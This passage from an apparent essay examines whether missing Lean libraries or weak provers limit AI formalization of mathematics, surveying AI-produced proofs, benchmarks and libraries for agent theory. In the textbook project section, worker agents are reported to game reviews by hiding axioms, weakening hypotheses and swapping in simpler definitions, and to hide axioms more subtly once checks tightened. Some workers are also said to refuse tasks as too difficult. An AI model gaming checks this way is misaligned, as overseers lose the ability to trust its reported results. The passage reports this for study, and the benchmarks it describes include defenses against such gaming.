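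The same rate gives only a rough guess for Lean, because it comes from other proof assistants in an earlier period. If a line of Lean averages 40 characters, the Liquid Tensor Experiment has about 3.5 megabytes of formal text and would have taken about 9 person-years. Mathlib, at its August 2025 size, would have taken about 180. Nobody measured either figure, and there seems to be no published estimate of Mathlib's labor. The one comparable published figure is for Mizar's library, whose 700 articles took about 90 person-years by Wiedijk's count.

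A factor of 4 is realistic only when the informal text proves most of what it uses. Wiedijk's example of a text that doesn't is a book on complex analysis, which will probably pass over the Jordan curve theorem in a few lines. The theorem states that a closed curve in the plane that doesn't cross itself separates an inside from an outside. Mizar's users had put around four person-years into its proof and written about 30 articles, but hadn't finished. At the average article length of 70 kilobytes, those articles total 2.1 megabytes. If the book has 300 characters on the theorem, the factor is already about 7,000.

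Papers on agents that reason by proof resemble the second case. They cite Gödel coding and the properties of provability in a sentence or two, because logicians already know them. Multiplying the length of such a paper by 4 would greatly underestimate the work of formalizing it, unless a library already supplied those results.

### Missing theory or slow writing?

None of this shows that the library was the bottleneck. Suppose a project needs *T* lines specific to its theorem and *S* lines of general theory that the library lacks, and each line takes its authors time *w*. The labor is about *w*(*T* + *S*). A better library reduces *S*, while a faster way to write formal mathematics reduces *w*. In all these projects people wrote both kinds of code by hand, so a large total could mean that much theory was missing, that every line was slow to write, or both.

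The `for_mathlib` folder allows a slightly better test. If Mathlib had already contained everything in it, the Liquid Tensor team would have written 35% to 42% fewer lines. Writing everything twice as fast would have halved the labor. By that measure, the project is at least as good an argument for faster provers as for larger libraries.

The calculation assumes that a line of general theory takes as much work as any other line, but it may well take more, since someone has to choose definitions that will suit later users. The folder also leaves out theory that had already moved to Mathlib. These corrections seem to matter, since Theorem 9.4 took less than six months and the remaining work, much of it general homological algebra, took more than thirteen. But the longer period also included difficult work on the particular spaces of measures in the theorem, and the records don't show how many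 people were active at each stage.

The share of reusable theory is better evidence about which projects do the work. The first project in an area has to write *S*, and later projects inherit it. The totals can be large even for famous theorems. Baanen and colleagues note that the formal proofs of the four color theorem and the Feit–Thompson theorem in the proof assistant Rocq are each about as long as the Mathematical Components library, which has 150,000 lines.

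In agent theory, Saitou and Noguchi did much of this initial work when they built Foundation, and Duclaux and colleagues then used that library. The library doesn't fully explain how quickly the second project went, because Duclaux and colleagues also used AI agents, so both *S* and *w* had fallen.

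## What AI systems have formalized at scale

In 2026 AI systems produced formal proofs far larger than any of these human projects, including much theory that Mathlib lacked. The AI projects differ in how much people had prepared in advance and how much anyone has published about their cost.

### Sphere packing

Math, Inc.'s AI system Gauss formalized the proofs of the densest ways to pack equal spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, in about 200,000 lines of Lean, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for the 8-dimensional proof and proved the 24-dimensional case with four colleagues. Gauss started from a repository with a human-written blueprint for the 8-dimensional case, and from the original paper for the 24-dimensional one.

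Gauss formalized the 24-dimensional proof without a blueprint, but that proof extends the method used in eight dimensions, and the finished code for eight dimensions presumably helped. The 200,000-line total covers both dimensions and doesn't separate supporting theory from the two main proofs, so the project is weak evidence about missing libraries.

### Twenty-six textbooks

Rammal and colleagues, a team at Meta, set out to formalize whole textbooks instead of single theorems. Their system, AutoformBot, ran mainly on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and worked through 26 open-access textbooks and sets of lecture notes, most of them from MIT. It handles a book as follows:

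1. A script lists the definitions and theorems to formalize, called targets.
2. An orchestrator agent reads the book and turns the targets into tasks, recording which tasks depend on which.
3. Once everything a task depends on is finished, a worker agent attempts it in a private copy of the project, with tools for running Lean and searching Mathlib.
4. A reviewer agent inspects the result. The system merges approved changes in batches and rebuilds the project, and if the build fails, it splits the batch until it finds the change responsible.
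5. When a task fails, another agent writes down the lessons, and the next worker has to read them before trying again.
6. After each merge, a supervisor grades the affected targets and orders repairs to any that fail.

Three AI judges score each target from 0 to 5. One assesses whether the Lean statement matches the book, another whether the proof contains real mathematical work, and the third the quality of the code. A target passes only if all three scores are at least 3. The judges can also trace a proof's dependencies, because a theorem may rely on an unproved assumption through several intermediate lemmas.

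The reviews were necessary because the workers cheated. Some hid axioms deep in the code or weakened a theorem's hypotheses. Others replaced a complicated object, such as a manifold, with an oversimplified definition, which could spoil every statement built on it. When Rammal and colleagues made the reviews stricter, the workers hid their axioms more subtly. Human experts inspected the output for one book and broadly agreed with the judges.

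AutoformBot formalized 2,855 of 4,007 targets, or 71%, in about 484,000 lines, but finished none of the books. The 71% can include targets that weren't proved all the way down to Mathlib, because a target could pass even if it relied on another target whose proof had a gap, and the system could assume results that the book itself didn't prove.

The averages hide large differences between subjects. The token counts in this table weight each kind of token by its typical price and include tokens used on failed targets.

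| Book | Targets formalized | Lines per formalized target | Tokens per formalized target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Analysis | 175 of 177 | 13 | 3 million |
| Theory of Probability | 84 of 100 | 98 | 38 million |
| Theory of Computation | 84 of 118 | 126 | 43 million |
| Representations of Lie Groups | 74 of 185 | 684 | 613 million |
| All 26 books | 2,855 of 4,007 | 169 | 64 million |

A result about representations of Lie groups took about 180 times as many tokens as real analysis, which is undergraduate material that Mathlib mostly covers. Part of the gap must come from harder proofs, but Rammal and colleagues report that the most difficult statements often relied on theory missing from both Mathlib and the book. Some workers refused such tasks as too difficult. Papers on agents that reason by proof would present the same problem.

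The project also included a small test of prover strength with the library held fixed. On a combinatorics book with 39 targets, AutoformBot completed 92% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 46% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the same number of tokens. How the agents were organized also mattered. In a separate comparison with a smaller budget, removing the supervisor reduced the share of targets completed from 77% to 51%. For this book, at least, a better prover helped a great deal without any change to Mathlib.

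The whole project used about 183 billion price-weighted tokens. At $5 per million ordinary input tokens, that comes to roughly $916,000, or $320 per formalized target. Rammal and colleagues estimate that their system already costs less per line than human experts, though its code is worse.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and in August 2026 dozens of Claude agents formalized a version of that proof in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the formalization contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 helper lemmas and 13 million lines, of which about 2.5 million are generated boilerplate.

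Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed when the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The team then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that members of Columbia University's DAPLab helped build. DAPLab (2026) describes its structure as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can prove a statement directly or derive it from simpler statements, which then need proofs. Many agents can work on the tree at once, and none has to remember the whole plan.

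A false statement in the tree could waste days of work, so other agents usually checked a new statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample before any agent had built on the lemma. After the run, the team compiled the entire proof as one project and checked it with two independent tools.

Mathlib already had the statement of the theorem, but it lacked much of the number theory and algebraic geometry used in the proof, including modular curves and their Jacobians, Hecke algebras, Néron models and Tate curves. Claude built these, though often only in the special cases the proof needed. People wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. During the run they made occasional suggestions, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority."

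Claude nevertheless had plenty of earlier human work to draw on. It followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's published exposition of the proof, took the opening steps from the blueprint of a project at Imperial College London, and adapted 106 files from that project and an older one.

The run generated about six billion output tokens with an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, the output would have cost about $300,000. The total would be higher because the tokens the agents read also cost money.

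### Eleven days and five years

Kevin Buzzard leads the project at Imperial College London, with a grant that runs from October 2024 to September 2029. Its five years and the other project's 11 days are not directly comparable because the two projects had different goals.

The ratio is too small in one respect, because the grant's goal is only to reduce the theorem to deep results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s, not to prove it completely. It is too large in other respects. Buzzard's team is building towards more general theorems by a more modern route, people review every change, and the general parts go into Mathlib, whereas Claude's code was not in a form that Mathlib would accept. Dozens of agents working for 11 days also adds up to hundreds of agent-days, and the human project had made some of that work easier.

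The agents' own forecasts also suggest that human experience predicts the pace poorly. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an argument by the mathematician Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, one agent needed two hours and sixteen minutes for a step that another had estimated would take weeks.

Buzzard called the result an extraordinary achievement and concluded that AI-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on. Some library builders doubt that such code is reusable. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard also says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The theorem was already known, and the new work was its formalization.

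### The Riemann hypothesis

Claude had no existing proof to translate for the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the distribution of the primes. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, as Lean code without a paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge's timeline for the work runs from October 6 to November 16, and that a draft in ordinary prose passed 250,000 pages.

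People contributed more to this proof than to the Fermat run. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta article describing months of repeated work with Claude under Alpöge's expert guidance. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how much compute the proof took.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the proof's code directly imports only Mathlib. Volunteers who mapped the proof found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). The rest builds the tools for that argument, including many established theories that Mathlib lacked. The best model's solutions in AutoformBench also consisted mostly of supporting material.

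Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter proof, again with Claude writing all the Lean. It comes in a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the compact edition proves exactly the same five theorems as the original and that six kernels accepted it.

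How much shorter it is depends on which lines one counts. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the original code, gives that code's exact length, and Jay gives the other figures. The count of 14.7 million appears to exclude blank lines.

| Lines counted | Original | Compact edition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines | 17,374,215 | About 113,000 | 154 |
| Code only | About 14.7 million | About 76,000 | 193 |
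| All lines against code only | 17,374,215 | About 76,000 | 229 |

The last row uses the two most widely quoted numbers, which were counted in different ways. A fair ratio is between 150 and 200.

### What the extra lines were

Theory missing from Mathlib accounts for very little of the original's length. The compact edition also starts from Mathlib, so Mathlib lacked at most 76,000 lines of what that version of the proof needs, or about half a percent of the original code. Little of the original was unused, either. The volunteers found that they could delete at most about 8% of it, and their trimmed version never compiled.

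Poor reuse probably explains more, though the best figures come from the Fermat proof. About two in five of the theorem statements in its proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. But exact copies make up only about a fifth of the lines, so deleting them would shorten the proof by a factor of only about 1.25. For poor reuse to explain a factor near 150, there would also have to be many near-copies, such as one lemma proved separately for slightly different cases.

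Sernau's method suggests that much of the length came from the way the agents searched. The method was to expand the definitions until the proof was one long, flat argument, look for simplifications, and then pack the result up again. This exposed redundant steps that the boundaries between files had hidden. Some parts needed new mathematics, including an argument that removed everything related to a conjecture of Vandiver. If Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis as it had on Fermat, it split the problem into pieces and proved each one separately. Working this way helps finish a proof quickly, but makes it harder to notice that two pieces overlap or that a shorter route exists.

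Line counts are therefore a bad way to convert machine work into human work. At the rate used earlier for human projects, the original would represent about 1,700 person-years and the compact edition about 8. The compact edition has about as many lines of code as the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

Line counts may also be misleading in agent theory. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines in the formalization by Duclaux and colleagues, and a rewrite might be far shorter, so the total may be a poor measure of how much theory was missing.

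### From famous theorems to agent theory

Claude finished the Fermat and Riemann proofs despite missing theory, which shows that a strong prover can write a large supporting theory itself. The textbook project used a weaker model and spread its budget over 26 books, and many of its targets that needed missing theory were expensive or remained unfinished. For a strong enough prover, then, a gap in the library may mainly add work rather than prevent a proof.

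But Claude had an advantage with definitions that it would lack in much of agent theory. Mathlib already contained the statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had vetted the latter. A wrong definition of a modular curve could have made the proof fail, but it couldn't have changed the final theorem's meaning. In the DupocBot theorem, bounded provability is part of the statement, so defining it wrongly would produce a different theorem. The textbook project is a better guide to such cases because definitions were part of its product, and its workers sometimes substituted easier ones.

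The literature also helped. Gauss and the Fermat agents had detailed proofs to follow. Claude had no such proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it had an expert's guidance and decades of published number theory. An AI formalizing theorems about provability can likewise draw on logic textbooks, but a new result on corrigibility may have only one short paper behind it.

Formalization may require less money than the largest projects suggest. Anthropic researchers took three days and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Jay quotes a commenter who had finished about 70% of a shortened Riemann proof with a single agent on a $100 ChatGPT plan.

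It is harder to know how often such attempts fail. Anthropic and Math, Inc. chose famous theorems and announced the ones they finished. Of these projects, only Meta's started with a fixed list of targets and reported how many it missed.

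## Controlled tests in which the supporting theory is missing

In the textbook project, Meta's agents chose many of their own definitions, and AI judges decided what counted as a success. The same group then built a stricter test, AutoformBench, which Arnal and colleagues published on November 26, 2026. Only the model varies in this test, so the scores show how far a better prover can make up for missing theory.

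### How AutoformBench works

The 341 tasks all fall outside Mathlib's direct coverage. They come from 24 advanced texts, mostly MIT course notes, on subjects from algebraic geometry to probability. PhD-level experts working for the annotation company Labelbox wrote the formal statements and any definitions and lemmas they required. A second expert reviewed each statement, and Arnal and colleagues then checked it with help from AI models.

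Each task has one or more blanks where a proof should go, for a total of 1,155 proof obligations. Most tasks (230) have a single blank, but one has 59. A model solves a task only if it fills every blank.

The model works as an agent in a folder that contains the formal statement, the textbook passage and the informal proof. It can edit files, run short pieces of Lean, build the whole project, and search Mathlib with Loogle. It may add its own definitions and lemmas, but it has no internet access, so it can't download someone else's library. A run ends when the model submits its final report or has used $200 worth of tokens at public prices. If the model gives up before spending $20, it usually gets an automatic prompt to keep working.

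To catch the kind of cheating seen in the textbook project, the grader copies only the model's own files into a clean version of the task. It then checks that the statements and fixed definitions are unchanged and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. A second, independent kernel rechecks every proof that passes.

### Results

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks, or 82%. The other eight models each solved between 150 and 211. The table also gives scores for four of the 24 texts, with the number of tasks in brackets.

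| Model | All tasks (341) | Theory of computation (8) | Probability (4) | High-dimensional statistics (25) | Elliptic curves (27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 7 | 4 | 25 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 4 | 4 | 25 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 4 | 3 | 25 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 4 | 4 | 22 | 7 |
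| Kimi K3 | 165 | 4 | 4 | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 4 | 3 | 22 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 4 | 2 | 21 | 4 |

All nine models solved the same 129 tasks, and all nine failed another 59. Mostly the same tasks were hard for each model. In 30 of the 36 pairs of models, the better model solved at least 95% of the tasks the weaker one solved. Astra solved 66 tasks that every other model missed, and missed only one that another model solved.

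Luck seems to have little effect on the results, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash each attempted a panel of 72 tasks three times, and each got the same result all three times on 69 of them. Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before acting, can have a large effect. At a lower setting, Sol's score fell from 201 to 114 and Gemini's from 179 to 136, but Opus 5 lost only seven tasks and Fable 5 lost none.

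The $200 cap rarely ended a run. Of the 1,369 failed runs, 1,327 ended because the model gave up. Astra was an exception. It used up the budget in 21 of its 60 failures, so a higher cap might have raised its score. Astra also sometimes gave up too soon. It solved 12 of the 13 tasks on which the program prompted it to keep working.

### What Astra had to write

Arnal and colleagues traced which parts of Astra's added code each accepted proof depends on (the live code), leaving out abandoned attempts. The median solution has 300 lines of live code and the longest has 2,640. Auxiliary lemmas appear in 92.9% of the solutions and new definitions in 73.3%, with medians of 20 lemmas and three definitions per solution. Supporting declarations make up 94% of the live code overall, and 93.4% in the tasks with a single blank.

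The longer Astra's solution to a task, the fewer of the nine models tended to solve it (correlation −0.84). Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends less on the field of mathematics than on a model's ability to build what the library lacks.

That conclusion is plausible, but these figures don't establish it. Supporting lemmas don't always fill gaps in a library, since AxiomProver wrote many of them for Putnam problems, whose vocabulary Mathlib already has. New definitions are better evidence of missing theory, though some may just be shorthand within one proof. So 94% is best read as an upper limit on how much of this code a larger library could have supplied. The correlation doesn't establish the conclusion either, since a harder theorem would probably need a longer proof even with a complete library. The figures also leave out the 60 tasks that Astra failed, where the gaps may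 have been larger.

### Removing tools and textbooks

To find out what the agents relied on, Arnal and colleagues took tools away and reran the panel of 72 tasks.

| Tools available | Tasks solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks solved by Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All tools (three runs) | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
| All except Loogle | 44 | 35 |
| All except short Lean runs | 45 | 36 |
| All except project builds | 39 | 24 |
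| No way to run Lean | 4 | 1 |
| File operations only | 1 | 1 |

Removing the Loogle search engine made almost no difference. The agents could still read Mathlib's files, so this doesn't mean they could have done without the library. Without Loogle, Sol's median number of file reads rose from about seven per run to 55.

The models did far worse without any feedback from Lean. A separate test on the 230 tasks with a single blank showed a similar drop. Sol solved six tasks and Gemini three when they had to answer in one reply without tools, compared with 163 and 148 when they worked as agents. Scores for provers that write a proof in one go are therefore a poor guide to what the same model can do as an agent.

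*SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 unfinished proofs from 78 active Lean projects, and its results also show the value of feedback. Claude Opus 4.5 filled 15.4% of the gaps with 32 independent attempts at each, and 27.1% with at most 16 attempts when it could see the error messages from previous ones. The best system filled 30.3%, and all the systems together filled 35.7%.

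In SorryDB, the people running each project have already written much of the surrounding theory. But a solution isn't allowed to import other files or add separate lemmas, so the benchmark can't show whether a prover could build what is missing. Some of the unproved statements may also be false, and the models tested date from 2025.

The textbook passages made no statistically significant difference to how many tasks either model solved. At their lower effort settings, Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the passages and 200 without, and Gemini solved 136 and 133. The passages did sometimes help with particular theorems. Opus 5 proved the Nagell–Lutz theorem, about points on elliptic curves, only when it had the book's sequence of lemmas. In another case, it got stuck following the book's approach and succeeded only without the passage.

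Arnal and colleagues attribute the small effect to how much mathematics the models have already learned. The result may not hold for a new theorem about corrigibility, which would not be in any model's training data.

### The scores closest to agent theory

None of the 24 texts is about decision theory, games or provability. Among their subjects, theory of computation is the closest to theorems about programs that reason about each other, while probability and high-dimensional statistics are closer to theorems about prediction.

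Astra did well on all three sets of tasks, but the sets are small. They also aren't random samples, because Arnal and colleagues chose tasks that were difficult but feasible. Even if they were random, solving seven of the eight tasks in theory of computation would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%, and solving all four in probability with a rate as low as 40%. Solving all 25 in high-dimensional statistics would put the rate at 86% or higher, but even the weakest model solved 21 of those.

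The formal statements in AutoformBench are also simpler than some in agent theory. Among the tasks that Astra solved, the median statement depends on five declarations written for the task, totaling 22 lines, and its longest chain of definitions built on one another has two links. The most complicated statements have chains of up to nine links and use as many as 293 lines. The DupocBot theorem needs so many definitions that its statement would be near or beyond the complicated end of this range, and experts would have had to write them all before the test began. Astra's score is therefore better evidence about a bound on a forecaster's errors, which is easier to state, than about the DupocBot theorem.

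*AIProver* includes LoCoBench, a benchmark that is closer in subject. Its 771 test theorems, none of which had a public Lean version, come from algebra, number theory, and a category covering foundations, logic and complexity. One source is a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic that studies weak versions of arithmetic. The system has to translate each statement into Lean as well as prove it.

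With four attempts per theorem, Claude Code correctly formalized 41.9% of the theorems on its own and 79.8% with AIProver as an add-on. The library was the same in both cases, so better organization of the agent's work nearly doubled the score. But the figures combine logic with the other subjects, so they don't show how much of the gain was in logic.

### How much a stronger prover achieves with the same library

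AutoformBench gives some support to both explanations, missing libraries and weak provers. Most of the code that a successful agent writes is supporting theory, so much of the difficulty probably lies there. But the strongest prover overcame far more of this difficulty than the others did with the same Mathlib.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9 and GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Sol failed 140 tasks, and Astra solved at least 80 of them. At its recent rate of growth, Mathlib would have gained roughly 77,000 lines across all of mathematics in those eight weeks. It seems unlikely that those lines would have helped Sol with close to 80 of the tasks, though nobody has checked.

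Prover strength clearly limits performance on tasks like these. Library coverage may too, since a model that failed with the existing Mathlib might have succeeded with a more complete one, but AutoformBench does not test this.

Studying failed attempts doesn't settle the question either. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 200 textbook problems in applied mathematics and sorted the failures by cause. The agent M2F failed 57 problems. Library trouble contributed to 31 of these failures and trouble with planning or sustaining a long proof to 39, with some failures in both groups. The other agent, Aristotle, had a similar pattern. But library trouble here includes misusing or inventing lemmas as well as lacking them, so 31 overstates the effect of missing theory.

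Comparing familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones can also confuse the effect of missing library support with that of harder mathematics. FATE, an algebra benchmark, has three levels, and the hardest, FATE-X, is more difficult than PhD qualifying exams and goes beyond Mathlib's coverage. According to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, popular open provers solved around 50% of the easiest level, 3% of the middle one and none of FATE-X. Mathlib covers less of the material at higher levels, but the mathematics also gets harder, and only 38% of the FATE-X tasks introduce any new definitions.

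### The same theorem with and without its lemmas

A cleaner test would give a prover the same theorem both with and without the supporting theory. A few studies have done something like this, mostly with weak provers or outside mathematics.

The closest test is *TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026), which has two versions of each of a set of classical theorems that already had Lean proofs. In the plain version, the prover gets only the final statement. The other version adds earlier results used in the original proof as hypotheses, which the prover can apply without proving them. Four small provers had 64 attempts at each version.

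| Prover | Solved without the lemmas | Solved with the lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 5.3% | 26.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 57 theorems, which would mean DeepSeek's prover went from solving three to solving 15. Of the four provers, it was the best at proving the lemmas themselves and gained the most from having them, while the weakest prover gained nothing. Among these provers, a library and a stronger prover each seem to make the other more useful.

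The relationship could reverse for an agent like Astra, which may have less to gain because it can write a few hundred lines of lemmas itself. The test also favors libraries, because Pham and colleagues selected the lemmas from a finished proof, whereas someone using a real library has to find the few relevant results among hundreds of thousands.

*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang et al., 2026) varied the definitions instead. It took 150 exercises from the Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which defines much of its vocabulary from scratch, and translated them into Mathlib's terms. The specialized provers' success rate was on average 26 percentage points lower on Tao's versions than on the Mathlib versions, and the rates of three general models were 13 to 23 points lower. On exercises that needed ten or more of Tao's definitions, the specialized provers solved an average of 6% of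 Tao's versions and 53% of the Mathlib versions.

One exercise is about backwards induction from a number *n*. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none. Tao defines the natural numbers from scratch, so the prover would have had to re-prove basic lemmas about addition and order first.

This result is worrying for agent theory, which uses many definitions that no prover has been trained on. But the models in TaoBench wrote each proof without feedback from Lean, and in AutoformBench even strong models solved almost nothing that way. Performance would probably drop less for an agent that can run Lean.

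In software verification, *VeriBase* (2026) compares a fixed model with and without a library collected from earlier tasks. The model solved 69% of the tasks without the library and 85% with it. The library had 5,940 declarations, which the system had generalized to apply to new tasks. With a mechanically collected library of 17,145 declarations, the model solved 65%, slightly fewer than with no library. So the number of declarations is a poor measure of how useful a library is to a prover.

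*CircuitProver* (2026) describes a similar comparison on 63 hardware tasks. Its agent solved all 63 with a library of lemmas. Without the library it solved 60 or 58, depending on whether it received advice on proving things about circuits. The library had little room to help because the agent solved nearly every task without it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Lean4Physics* that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 7.5% of 200 physics problems without the physics library in its prompt and 39.5% with it. The problem statements used the library in both cases, so the experiment measured the benefit of showing a model the library rather than the benefit of having built it.

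### The missing experiment

Apparently, no one has published a test of a frontier agent on theorems that need a lot of supporting theory, with and without that theory. *MathlibLemma* (2026), which describes a system for generating small lemmas that Mathlib lacks, leaves a controlled test of whether such lemmas help later proofs to future work.

For agent theory, the experiment could go as follows:

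1. Choose about 20 theorems on agents that reason by proof, including the one about DupocBot, whose supporting theory exists in Foundation.
2. Put the definitions needed to state each theorem in a fixed file, so that the statement is the same in every run.
3. Run a weaker and a stronger prover on each theorem, with the rest of Foundation available and with it hidden.
4. Repeat each run three times, and record the cost as well as whether the proof succeeded.

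This makes 240 runs. Runs in AutoformBench cost about $41 each on average, so the whole experiment might cost around $10,000. With the same $200 cap per run, it would cost at most $48,000.

Hiding a library is technically possible. *Ablation and the Meno* (2026) used a whitelist to control which results a prover could use for three theorems from Tao's book. The whitelist blocked Mathlib's own versions of the theorems and allowed only what Tao's code had used up to that point. The prover still proved all three repeatedly. Removing what a model learned about a library in training is harder. Foundation is public, so a model may be able to reproduce parts of it from memory. A library finished after the model's training would avoid this problem.

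The library also shouldn't contain lemmas written for the theorems being tested, or it would give away parts of their proofs, as the extra hypotheses in TheoremBench do. For DupocBot, this means using the version of Foundation from before Duclaux and colleagues started their project.

If the stronger prover fails without Foundation and succeeds with it, the prover needs the library for those theorems. If the prover succeeds either way, the library only saves money, and it is worth building only if enough theorems will use it. For example, a library that cost $20,000 and saved $200 per theorem would pay for itself after 100 theorems, which may be more than a small field will formalize soon.

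AutoformBench can't measure this kind of saving, because each task has its own folder. An agent that works on several theorems about elliptic curves may have to rebuild the same theory for each one. Arnal and colleagues propose testing next whether agents can recognize theory that several tasks share, build it once and reuse it. Their tasks are public, so someone could also move the general lemmas from Astra's solutions into a shared library and see how many more tasks the weaker models solve.

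## An inventory of Lean libraries for agent theory

AutoformBench let its agents import only Mathlib. Someone formalizing a theorem about agents has more to draw on, because several smaller libraries cover parts of the subject. If Mathlib lacks something that a theorem needs, there are three possibilities:

- nobody has formalized it, as far as anyone can tell;
- the code exists in another library;
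- the pieces exist, but their definitions don't fit together.

A concept that nobody has formalized needs a definition and lemmas. Code in another library may only need to be imported, if it builds with the same versions of Lean and Mathlib. When two libraries define the same concept differently, someone usually has to prove that the definitions agree, but sometimes they aren't equivalent and someone has to choose between them.

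### Computability and running time

Mathlib has a theory of partial recursive functions, the functions computable by programs that may run forever on some inputs, including a proof that the halting problem is undecidable. This is enough for many theorems about what an agent could compute with unlimited time. Theorems about agents with limited time also need a machine model and a way to count steps.

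Lean users have written at least four such models. Mathlib's *Turing machines* defines a sequence of machine languages, from basic Turing machines to more convenient languages. Mathlib's *Computable functions* builds on one of these to define what a machine can compute in polynomial time. CSLib's *Single-Tape Turing Machines* describes a machine whose single tape is infinite in both directions. Complexitylib uses machines with several tapes. Atlas, a library on Rammal's website, follows the definition in Sipser's textbook.

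On paper the differences hardly matter, because the standard simulations between such machines preserve polynomial time, but a Lean proof can't use that fact until someone formalizes the simulations. Complexitylib has the most theory of the four, including the classes P, NP, BPP and PSPACE, the time hierarchy theorem, the NP-completeness of satisfiability, and a universal machine with polynomial simulation overhead. These results don't automatically apply to polynomial time as Mathlib defines it.

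CSLib is meant to become for computer science what Mathlib is for mathematics. In *CSLib*, Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) describe TimeM, a lighter way to count steps. A function returns its result with a step count, which rises by one each time the function reaches a tick placed by the programmer. In their example, merge sort needs at most *n*⌈log₂ *n*⌉ comparisons for a list of length *n*. The count is right only if the ticks are in the right places. TimeM also can't be used directly to prove that no algorithm solves a problem faster than some bound. A theorem about all polynomial-time traders would be difficult for the same reason, because TimeM measures individual programs and doesn't define a class of them. Barrett and colleagues plan to add explicit machine models for such cases.

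Missing complexity theory has held up at least one project. Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, formalized 11 papers on economics and computation and left three unfinished. Two of the three, on auctions and fair division, are complete except for results from computational complexity, which Garg considered out of scope and is waiting for libraries such as CSLib to cover. Because Garg chose to leave the missing theory to others, this case isn't evidence that a prover would have failed to write it.

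### Kolmogorov complexity and universal prediction

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and universal prediction uses it to measure how simple a hypothesis is. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes a formalization of the basic properties of Kolmogorov complexity in about 5,800 lines of HOL4, another proof assistant. Catt left the universal distribution used for prediction and theorems about intelligent agents for later work.

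The Lean work started later and has gone further. Milovanov's *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity* (2026) announced a library in February that covered much the same basics, such as the proof that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. By June its overview, *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, listed semimeasures (like probability distributions, except that the probabilities may add up to less than 1) and lemmas about mixing them. The current overview, *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, adds Solomonoff induction, the standard form of universal prediction. The entry in Lean's package index, Reservoir's *kolmogorov_complexity* (2026), dates the latest release to November 15.

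One of the newer theorems concerns a predictor that uses one hypothesis at a time. After seeing a string *x*, it chooses the computable measure *Q* that minimizes 3*K*(*Q*) − log₂ *Q*(*x*), where *K* is complexity, so it trades simplicity against fit. If the data come from any computable source, the expected sum of its squared errors is finite. The formalization also includes a counterexample to a lemma in the published proof. Much of the supporting theory for theorems about prediction already exists outside Mathlib, and most of it appeared within nine months.

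Milovanov's library also proves Chaitin-style incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about the complexity of particular strings. It proves them for an abstract formal system with certain assumed properties, not for a concrete theory of arithmetic. To apply the theorems to one of Foundation's concrete theories of arithmetic, someone would have to show that the theory has these properties.

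### Probability over whole histories

An agent and its environment take turns, and each response can depend on everything that came before. Mathlib's *Markov Kernels* defines kernels, which can represent one turn by assigning a measure over outcomes to each possible situation. A policy is a kernel from histories to actions, and an environment is a kernel from histories and actions to percepts, which consist of an observation and a reward.

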